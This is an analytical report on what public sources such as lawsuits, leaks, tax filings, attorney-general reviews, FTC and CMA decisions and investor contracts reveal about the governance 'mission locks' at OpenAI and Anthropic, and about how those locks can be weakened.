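The verdict also provides little evidence of what the public could have known. Musk testified that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, while OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have known much earlier. Musk had received the 2018 term sheet by email, and Altman had sent him the 2019 announcement for approval before publication. A court can reasonably expect someone with that access to notice a problem sooner than someone who had only OpenAI's website.

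Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times still described this appeal as a plan, though it reported that xAI's appeal in a separate trade secrets case was already under way. If Musk wins a new trial, the parties may introduce more documents as evidence.

### The exit agreements

On 18 May 2024, two years before the trial, Vox reported on a leaked agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. A passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describes a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

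The same day, Altman replied that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He apologized for the provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Four days later, Vox published some of the documents. A separation letter told employees with vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep the units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after only seven days. The incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity also contained the language on taking back equity. They carried Altman's signature and were dated 10 April 2023.

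OpenAI did not dispute that the provision existed. In a message to employees, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's report, Kwon said the provision had been in place since 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. OpenAI also said it was contacting former employees to release them from the ban on criticism, according to a summary by the news aggregator Best of AI.

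The spokesperson's statement about what OpenAI had done may well be true, but the leaked text shows what it had the power to do. An employee with a week to decide would reasonably worry about that power. Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument about Anthropic's trustees, who might avoid upsetting stockholders even if stockholders never used their override.

The signatures show that senior executives approved documents containing the terms, but they don't prove that the executives knew about the terms, because executives sign many documents without reading them closely. If Altman and Kwon did know, their first public statements were misleading. If they didn't, OpenAI's leaders went about five years without noticing a provision in the company's own documents that affected much of the staff's wealth. In that case, outsiders have reason to be careful with even an executive's sincere summary of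 a governing document.

These agreements were not mission locks, but they affected whether outsiders would learn that a mission lock had changed. Current and former employees are among the few people likely to notice that a company has altered its profit cap or narrowed its board's powers. The exit terms gave them a strong financial reason to keep quiet, and the ban on mentioning the agreement made it hard for outsiders to know why they were silent.

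### "The OpenAI Files"

*The OpenAI Files* (2025), by The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, is mostly a compilation, though its title suggests another leak. The watchdog groups published it on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was planning its restructuring. Fortune (2025) described its sources as legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and noted that much of the information had already appeared elsewhere. The groups say they took no funding or direction from Musk, xAI or any other competitor of OpenAI.

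Its most useful contribution on mission locks is to place OpenAI's public statements side by side. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had designed OpenAI LP to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation, which would have to "balance" the interests of shareholders, other affected people and the public. Together the statements show that OpenAI was planning to replace a rule that put the mission first with one that weighed it against other interests, though each statement looks reassuring on its own.

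The report also argued that the nonprofit would lose some of the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Readers could not settle this from the report because they needed the new governing documents, which OpenAI had not yet adopted.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year, but the resulting report could offer only a "best guess" at the company's corporate structure, as Field wrote in The Verge. Research that could not reliably establish which company owned which could hardly show how their private agreements could change.

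### Late, partial and sometimes superseded

Outsiders usually saw these documents years after someone wrote them. For some, the relevant terms had already changed.

| Document | Written | Seen by the public | Position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI LP term sheet | August 2018 | By April 2026 | The 2019 agreement, and then the 2025 restructuring, had replaced it |
| Microsoft board memo on its target return | January 2023 | May 2026 | OpenAI had replaced capped returns with shares |
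| Incorporation documents for the employees' equity company | April 2023 | May 2024 | OpenAI disowned the power to take back vested equity |

The leak was much faster than the lawsuit and led OpenAI to abandon the exit terms within days, while people could still benefit. But a leak depends on someone willing to take a personal risk, and the exit agreements made that risk larger. Even with the legal right to sue and the large amount of money a lawsuit requires, Musk waited more than two years between his first complaint and the trial.

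Readers can also mistake one version of a document for another. The Verge quotes the nonprofit's founding certificate as limiting it to "charitable purposes", while PC Gamer quotes "charitable and/or educational purposes". The two outlets may have read different versions, or one may have misquoted the certificate. Readers can check the certificate against Delaware's file, but they have no official copy against which to check a leaked operating agreement.

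Missing evidence is the hardest to interpret. If the exhibits contain no clause that lets investors override the nonprofit, one may still exist in a sealed document, in an agreement that neither side wanted to use, or in an amendment that the parties signed after discovery ended.

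## What regulators' reviews and tax filings made public about OpenAI

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI is a charity, so it must disclose some information even without a lawsuit or leak. Each year it files a tax return called Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and it must give a copy to anyone who asks. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and released documents about it.

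### What the tax returns said

A Form 990 reports a charity's mission, income, spending, directors, senior pay and related companies. Two of its questions are relevant to mission locks. In one, the charity must say whether it has significantly changed its governing documents and describe any such changes, though it generally need not attach them. In the other, it must say whether and how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public, but it can answer that it doesn't.

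From its founding, OpenAI said in its tax filings that any member of the public could review copies of its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) reports that when a reporter requested them in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations.

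The request came a month after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman. He had personal investments in AI startups and a maker of nuclear reactors, so the conflict-of-interest policy might have shown how far the new board could restrain him.

OpenAI's explanation may be true, but its answer on the tax form only described a practice, which it could drop without anyone's consent. The public learned of the new policy because a reporter happened to ask.

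Some of OpenAI's governance documents were available outside the company. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) bears a Delaware filing stamp, and the nonprofit included a copy when it registered as a charity in California in 2017. California also asks corporations to submit their current bylaws when they register, so someone whose request OpenAI had refused could have looked there, though the version on file might have been years out of date. Neither document would have revealed the profit cap, which was in the for-profit subsidiaries' private agreements.

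Form 990s also become public late. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, pointed out in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that OpenAI's return for 2024 came out in November 2025. A change made in January 2024 could therefore have taken 22 months to appear. Ebrahim also noticed that OpenAI had rewritten its mission statement. It had previously aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new mission, quoted in Fortune (2026), omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

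The mission statement on a nonprofit's tax return only describes its mission. Its legal purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation, and changing one does not change the other. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described OpenAI's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Readers had good reason to ask why the reference to safety had disappeared from the tax return, but they would have had to check the certificate to learn whether the nonprofit's legal purpose had changed.

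### Three papers from the restructuring

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a for-profit company. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business but later changed the plan. Under the final plan, its for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through Class N shares. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.) Three papers on the new structure became public in the last week of October 2025.

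Delaware Attorney General Jennings's office released its Statement of No Objection, with a summary, on 28 October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. On amendments, the summary says only that the attorney general will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

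**California's memorandum.** The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta published its agreement with OpenAI in full. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the same powers over directors that Delaware's summary describes, but only "so long as" the Foundation holds its Class N shares, a condition the summary leaves out. The Foundation's board can give up those shares. The memorandum also lists the changes that need the Foundation's written approval.

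OpenAI publicly filed the **certificate of incorporation of OpenAI Group PBC** with Delaware. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reported that the state approved the 30-page document on the morning of 28 October. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, pointed out that under the certificate a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove directors. Neither Delaware's summary nor California's memorandum mentions this power. The other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

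Both attorneys general's papers are accurate about the Foundation's power over directors if read closely, because they use "sole" only for the power to appoint. But *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a law firm's summary on JD Supra, said the Foundation had "exclusive authority to appoint and remove" directors.

Stockholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but doing so without the Foundation would be hard. The Foundation received 26% of the company's equity, less than the third it would need to block a removal by itself. If every share carries one vote, the other stockholders hold 74% of the votes, and they would need about 90% of those to reach two thirds. On a board of nine, they could then remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

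New funding can make removal easier. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake might have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At that level, about 86% of the other stockholders would be enough for removal.

### The clause on amendments

The most general protection in the certificate, which the California Attorney General's memorandum quotes, requires the Foundation's approval for changes to the company's certificate or bylaws that would "disproportionately and adversely affect the rights of the holder of Class N Common Stock". The clause covers changes made "by way of merger", so the company cannot use a merger to avoid needing that approval.

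The important word in this clause is "disproportionately". Suppose the company wants to delete the limit on how many directors stockholders can remove in a year. The Foundation could argue that this hurts the Class N holder in particular, because it appointed those directors. The company could answer that every stockholder gains the same power and that the Foundation can still appoint whomever it likes. If the company is right, this clause doesn't require the Foundation's approval for the change.

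The Foundation must approve any change to Article III of the certificate, which states the mission, whether or not the change harms the Class N holder. According to Not For Private Gain, the same article requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation must also approve any sale of material assets, any new Class N shares, and any new stock that can vote for directors, except for some Class B stock.

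Outsiders can learn from these clauses whose consent the company needs, but that consent may not be very independent. By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. If those nine supported an amendment as company directors, they would then vote on it again as Foundation directors, although their legal duties in that role are different.

### Who would hear about a change

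The attorneys general negotiated the right to hear about some changes in advance. The table sets out what the California Attorney General's memorandum provides.

| What changes | The Foundation's role | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| The mission in the company's certificate | Must approve | Notice at least 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | Must approve | The same 21 days' notice |
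| The company's bylaws | Must approve only if the change disproportionately harms the Class N holder | No specific notice |
| The company's governance guidelines | Must approve | No specific notice |
| The powers of the safety committee | The committee belongs to the Foundation's board | Advance notice of material changes, with no set number of days |
| The contract that lets the committee block the company's decisions | Is a party to it | A copy of any material amendment, "promptly" |

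The committee in the last two rows is the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of an AI model. Its power over the company comes from a contract between the company and the Foundation, which the two could change without amending the certificate.

The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI or the attorney general to tell the public about any of these changes. If the Foundation planned to approve a new mission on 1 March 2027, it would have to notify the attorney general by 8 February, and the notice wouldn't count until it contained all the material facts. The attorney general would then have three weeks to examine the plan, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and object. Outsiders might hear nothing until the company filed the amended certificate, and changes to a bylaw or contract might never appear in a public file.

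OpenAI and the attorney general can also end the memorandum itself by written consent, and it doesn't require them to announce that they have done so.

### What the attorneys general could see

Neither Delaware's summary nor California's memorandum lists the documents that officials read. Jennings's office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the whole transaction, so it very probably saw the main contracts. The two offices' papers and the campaign's two reports point to several documents or terms that the public still lacked in September 2026:

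- **The resolution that defines the safety committee's powers.** The Foundation's board adopted it on 15 September 2024. California's memorandum quotes one phrase from it.
- **The contract that gives the committee its approval right.** OpenAI agreed to send California a copy. Not For Private Gain wrote that the company had revealed nothing about this right, including whether it was still in place.
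- **The Support and Services Agreement.** It governs what staff and technology the company must give the Foundation for free. The memorandum says that the Foundation's board settles disagreements and that nobody can end the agreement without the Foundation's consent.
- **The company's bylaws and any agreements among its stockholders.** The memorandum says that "definitive documents" further describe the Foundation's approval rights, but it doesn't name them.
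- **The financial terms.** These include the profit caps that the Foundation gave up and the details of a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value rises enough.

The contract on the approval right probably matters most. It covers decisions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not explained publicly what it thinks those words include. Under the memorandum, they include decisions to release a new model, but it is unclear whether they include a military contract or a cut to the safety research budget. If the approval contract defines the words narrowly, the committee has much less power than the published papers suggest, and an amendment to the definition could reduce it further.

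Whether the Foundation receives shares under its warrant may also depend on unpublished wording. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years". Not For Private Gain described the condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years. If the price were twelve times its starting level in year 8 but only eight times in year 15, the Foundation would get its shares under the campaign's description, but perhaps not under OpenAI's. Neither account gives the number of shares at stake.

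### What an official's review is worth to an outsider

An attorney general has powers that an ordinary reader doesn't. Jennings could spend a year on her review and negotiate before deciding whether to object, and the Delaware and California offices can both take OpenAI to court. Under Delaware law, her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI also had a strong reason to be truthful, because California's decision not to object depended on OpenAI disclosing all material facts.

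Outsiders can rely on the review most where an official put a specific fact in writing. For example, California's memorandum states that only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. If a secret agreement had let investors seize those shares, OpenAI would have had to mislead a law enforcement agency about the most important term of the deal, which seems very unlikely. So outsiders can be fairly confident that no such agreement existed in October 2025, even without reading the private contracts.

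The review is much weaker evidence about anything the officials did not write down. The committee's contract could define "safety and security" narrowly without contradicting any sentence in the memorandum. Officials may have read such a definition and thought it acceptable, or they may have negotiated a broad one, and the memorandum does not show which.

Officials also verified less for themselves than one might assume. The California Attorney General's memorandum states that the office was "expressly and solely relying" on the information and representations that OpenAI provided. It presents even the claim that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit as something the attorney general relied on, rather than as his own finding. Delaware went further by having an expert adviser, Moelis, examine the price, but its announcement doesn't give Moelis's conclusions or any valuation.

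Officials were deciding whether to oppose a transaction, and they could accept a weak clause in return for a stronger one elsewhere. An outsider studying a mission lock may want to know exactly how many votes it would take to change a particular clause, and can't learn that from a statement of "no objection".

The original review also becomes less useful as OpenAI changes its documents. OpenAI agreed to notices and regular meetings that should keep the attorneys general better informed than the public, but outsiders can't see whether this is happening. California's office is entitled to meet the company's senior staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Not For Private Gain found no public information on how often these meetings took place or what they covered. Both attorneys general are also elected, and a successor might take less interest in OpenAI.

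### What has appeared since

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the two states. It rated only five as "compliant" and another eight as "presumed compliant", the latter mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It had doubts or was still waiting for evidence about the other seven. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but it presumed compliance so often more because documents were missing than because of its opinions.

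The group reported that the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring, which anyone can check with Delaware. The group also knew of no event that would have required 21 days' notice to the attorneys general, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI doesn't have to publish such notices.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but it doesn't reveal which models were involved or the terms of the contract behind that power.

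OpenAI also promised California that the company would publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared by early September. By the same deadline, OpenAI also had to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. It had not named one as of September, and the two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. The Foundation's Form 990 for 2025, the first to cover the restructuring, was due in mid-November 2026 if it took the usual extension.

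A stock-market listing would make far more public. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* quoted the company as writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported that OpenAI had not decided when to list and had said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. When Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* described OpenAI's listing as planned for 2027.

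Until OpenAI files publicly, SEC staff are another group of officials who can read documents that the public can't. Anthropic added its founders' controlling share during the confidential stage of its own filing, so OpenAI's structure may also change after its first draft. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. The attorneys general would be entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to any material reduction in the Class N powers. The public would have to wait for the registration statement to learn of the change, unless someone leaked the draft.

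## What is known of investors' contracts and side letters

The attorneys general's papers on OpenAI deal mainly with the Foundation and the company it controls. Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors have separate contracts, as do Anthropic's investors, and a contract can weaken a mission lock without changing the charter.

### How a contract can weaken a lock

In the invented case of Halden AI, a trust elects three of the company's five directors. An investor offers the company $4 billion in four yearly payments and asks for special terms.

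The simplest such term is a consent right. If Halden needs the investor's approval to replace its chief executive, the trust's directors can still vote to dismiss her, but the vote has no effect until the investor agrees.

A funding condition does not change the directors' powers, but it makes them expensive to use. Suppose Halden receives each $1 billion payment only if its revenue reaches a target. The directors have the legal right to hold back a new model for three months of safety tests, but if the delay makes Halden miss the target, the company loses a $1 billion payment. A repayment trigger is harsher, because the investor can demand back money that Halden may already have spent. A conversion trigger turns a loan into shares when some event occurs. If those shares carry votes, the conversion can shift the balance of power among stockholders on a date that outsiders cannot predict.

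Exclusivity makes all these terms harder to resist, because if Halden has promised to buy its computing power only from the investor, it can't easily switch suppliers after a dispute. Information rights are usually harmless, but an investor who hears early about a planned safety decision has time to argue against it before the trustees or the public know. A voting agreement could go further and commit the founders' votes, or even the trust's.

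Investors have ordinary reasons to ask for such terms. Someone who puts $4 billion into a young company will want updates on its progress and some protection if its plans change. A clause that makes financial sense for these reasons can still constrain the company's mission.

### The Moelis decision and Section 122(18)

Delaware law has recently become friendlier to contracts of this kind. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business. Moelis & Company, the investment bank that later advised Delaware's attorney general on OpenAI, had agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of 18 kinds of action. A pension fund that owned the bank's stock sued. On 23 February 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled that many of the founder's rights were invalid because the company had granted them in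 a contract instead of its charter (*Uncertainty on Governance Rights in Stockholders Agreements Continues*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

Moelis could lawfully have had nearly all the same control through the charter or a "golden share", which carries special control rights but no claim on profits. Laster noted this himself, according to *Moelis and Its Aftermath*, an account by the law firm PierFerd. The choice between a charter and a contract may have been a technicality to the founder, but it matters a great deal to outsiders because anyone can order a private company's charter from the state. If the ruling had stood, private companies would have had to disclose many of these powers in public filings.

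Many companies had similar agreements, and within months Delaware's legislature passed an amendment adding Section 122(18) to the Delaware Code, effective 1 August 2024. The section lets a corporation make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite Section 141(a). The board decides the minimum that the company must receive in return, according to *What's Next After 2024 Market Practice DGCL Amendments*, by the law firm Pryor Cashman. The amendment also covers older agreements, except in lawsuits that had ended or were already pending when it took effect.

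Under Section 122(18), a contract term must be one that a charter could lawfully contain, according to another law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. An investor also can't enforce a term that contradicts the company's actual charter. If Halden's charter gives only the trust the power to remove certain directors, a private promise to an investor can't take that power away. But charters leave most business decisions to the board, and an investor can bargain for a veto over any of them.

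*The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It*, an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called the amendment "truly revolutionary" and argued that it would frustrate the corporation's purpose of committing capital for the long term. The case for the amendment is that companies had long relied on these agreements, as Laster acknowledged, and that a ruling that they were void threatened many existing deals.

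On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. It held that the pension fund had sued too late, nine years after the parties signed the agreement. The court did not decide whether the founder's rights violated § 141(a). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicted that the ruling would make similar challenges harder in practice.

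Laster (2026) set out the reasoning in a later case, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*. The terms were "voidable" rather than void because Moelis & Company could have put them in its charter. A voidable term takes effect unless someone challenges it successfully, and a company can defeat the challenge by showing it came too late. The time limit is normally three years from the signing, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. A stockholder in a private company might not learn of an agreement in that time. Delaware courts sometimes allow longer for wrongs that nobody could have discovered, but the stockholder would first have to persuade the court that this exception applies. Members of the public cannot bring such a claim at all.

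The Goosehead case also shows how much one of these contracts can cover. When the insurance company Goosehead went public in 2018, its founders and other early owners signed an agreement with it. As long as they hold at least 10% of the stock, Goosehead needs their approval to amend its charter or bylaws, enter a materially new line of business, or hire or dismiss its chief executive. They can also nominate candidates for a majority of the board seats. They have since sold enough shares to lose their voting majority but have kept these powers.

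If an AI developer had signed the same terms, the investors could not delete its mission lock alone. But they could stop the company from repairing a weak one, or stop the trust's directors from dismissing a chief executive. Goosehead is a listed company, so its stockholders could read the agreement and sue, whereas a private company would not have had to file it.

A settlement that Laster approved in June 2026 lets Goosehead's board act without the owners' approval when it reasonably decides that its legal duties require it to. The settlement also removed the hiring and dismissal of senior officers from the list of decisions that need the owners' approval. The exception for legal duties might be of limited help to a public benefit corporation, because its directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against the mission and would struggle to show that their duties required any particular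 safety decision.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found, and withheld

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has seen more of the AI investors' contracts than almost any other outsider. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September. The Commission voted to release the staff's findings on 17 January 2025, with two commissioners dissenting in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

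The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) confirms that investors had rights the companies had not announced. At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with or advise the developer. One gave the investor input on a subject that the FTC redacted, and at least one entitled the investor to advance notice of important decisions.

The staff combined or anonymized the companies' information to protect trade secrets, so readers usually can't tell which of the three partnerships had which term. A term attributed to "at least one" partnership could belong to one, two or all three. Someone studying Anthropic's trust can learn that an investor in one of the two developers had a consultation right, but not whether that investor was Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The staff also noted that some of these rights had been used much more than others,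 but didn't identify which ones.

One of the anonymous terms could affect safety directly. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its investor's cloud service equal to those it offered customers itself, so it could not release a new model through its own service first. A cautious developer might want to release there first because it can monitor customers' use more closely and withdraw the model quickly if something goes wrong. The FTC was concerned with competition and did not discuss this reason for a staggered release.

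Investors also had access to some of the developers' core technology. In November 2023, while OpenAI's board was trying to replace Sam Altman, Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", a remark the FTC quotes from press coverage. If Nadella was right, Microsoft could carry on with what it already had even if OpenAI's directors halted their own company's work.

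The report also describes other sources of influence. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and some investors saw weekly revenue figures. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but it lost no formal power because observers attend board meetings without a vote. A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

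The FTC relied on the press for one figure, repeating a January 2023 Fortune report that Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were capped at $92 billion. The figure was therefore public, though unconfirmed, more than three years before Musk's lawyers produced Microsoft's own memo.

The staff warned that their report was not a formal legal analysis. They examined how the partnerships might affect competition, and did not work out what would happen under each contract if a developer's board put safety ahead of revenue.

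### The British decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to decide whether it could review them as mergers. It closed all three cases without a full investigation:

- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** Anthropic's British turnover was too small for a review, and the two companies' combined share of the market did not meet the alternative test.
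- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** The CMA decided that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognizes.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** The CMA decided that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved up to actual control.

The CMA accepted that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy, and closed the case because that influence had not become control. The decision therefore doesn't show that Microsoft had little power over OpenAI. The CMA decided the Amazon case on the size of the businesses, so that decision is poor evidence of how much influence Amazon's contract gave it over Anthropic. Only the Google decision directly supports the claim that Anthropic is independent of an investor, and Google's relationship with Anthropic has grown a great deal since 2024.

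### Microsoft's clause on artificial general intelligence

The best-known investor term in AI began as a safeguard that let OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity, keep the most powerful technology from Microsoft, the company's largest investor. OpenAI explained on its website in 2023 that Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

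In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different definition of AGI in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system that outperforms people at most work but costs too much to run would be AGI under the public definition but not under the private one. Microsoft would then keep its licence to a system that the safeguard was meant to withhold.

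In a fuller account in June 2025, WIRED reported that the board could still declare AGI alone under OpenAI's own definition, which would cut Microsoft off from the new technology. According to WIRED, the profit test belonged to a second concept, "sufficient AGI", and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had passed the test. If so, the board had kept more of its power than the first reports suggested. Neither company had published the contract, so outsiders could not tell how the two tests fitted together or which of Microsoft's rights each one governed. If the reports are right, the 2023 change was a quiet amendment to a safeguard that OpenAI was still describing on its website.

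OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025, the day the restructuring closed. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft may also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

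The panel is in one way a stronger safeguard than leaving the decision to a board, since OpenAI can't declare AGI merely to escape a commercial deal. But the declaration now has much less effect, because the new terms let Microsoft use AGI for years, while the original clause would have denied it access. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or publish the definition it would apply.

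Microsoft and OpenAI revised the deal again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI is to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit. These payments continue regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so they no longer depend on whether anyone declares AGI. The companies disclosed both revisions when they made them, unlike the reported change of 2023, but they again published summaries rather than the contract.

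### Money that depended on the restructuring

Other investors had terms that put pressure on the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. According to press reports, investors who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The following spring, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion round. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. In September 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) still described much of OpenAI's valuation as contingent on the restructuring.

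None of these investors could vote to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's directors had to agree to the restructuring, and the attorneys general could object. But the directors knew that refusing might cost the company $20 billion from one funding round and force it to repay investors in another. They could have concluded in good faith that the mission required them to accept, since a company that had run out of money could not pursue it.

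The conditions may have had less effect on the final terms than these sums suggest. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the investors still accepted the restructuring. They apparently cared most about replacing capped returns with ordinary shares. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the investors waived a condition requiring a particular form of control or never had one.

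### Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic

Far more has become public about Anthropic's investors since its stock-market registration. The registration's exhibits include five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The terms that could put pressure on the mission mostly concern money and computing power. The amounts in the table come from Rijo and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO: Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder*.

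| Term | What it could do to a safety decision |
|---|---|
| Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets | Delaying or withdrawing a product could cost Anthropic funding as well as sales |
| Amazon provides up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones | Slowing the growth of computing could delay the money |
| Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036 | Using less computing would not reduce the total bill |
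| Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued in a "Breach Period" | A breach would make later borrowing more expensive |

The commitment to Amazon is perhaps the clearest example. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of services by the deadline, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Training fewer or smaller models would therefore save Anthropic much less money than it would save a company that paid for computing as it went.

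The Broadcom notes carry a higher interest rate during a Breach Period, and the term's relevance to Anthropic's mission depends on what begins one. If only missed payments or similar defaults can, the term has little to do with the mission. It would matter more if a change in Anthropic's governance or business plans could begin one. The higher rate adds up quickly because Anthropic pays interest by adding it to the debt every quarter. After four years, a $10 billion note would grow to about $14.3 billion at 9% and about $16.7 billion at 13%.

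Amazon has few of the formal rights that could be used to override the trust. Its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer. Google's shares are also non-voting, so neither company could use those shares to vote against the trust, except where the law gives non-voting stock a vote. This confirms Brian Israel's main point in 2024, when Stein-Perlman was worried about the same two investors.

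The strategic partners' Class N shares have no votes only while the partners hold them. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when the partners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppose a company has 70 million Class A shares and 30 million Class N shares. An investor with 14 million Class A shares has 20% of the Class A votes. If the partners sell all their shares to unaffiliated buyers, the investor's share of those votes falls to 14%. At Anthropic, such sales would not change the founders' 50.1%, but they could change the result of any vote that counts Class A separately.

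Press accounts also describe a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership, but later figures are hard to reconcile with it. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian trade report that relays TechCrunch, put Amazon's stake in Anthropic after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon would have had 23.8% if it had converted all its notes into shares. The cap may count shares on a different basis or apply only to certain conversions, or the parties may have changed it before the listing. Readers would need to see the clause and any amendments before relying on the 12% figure.

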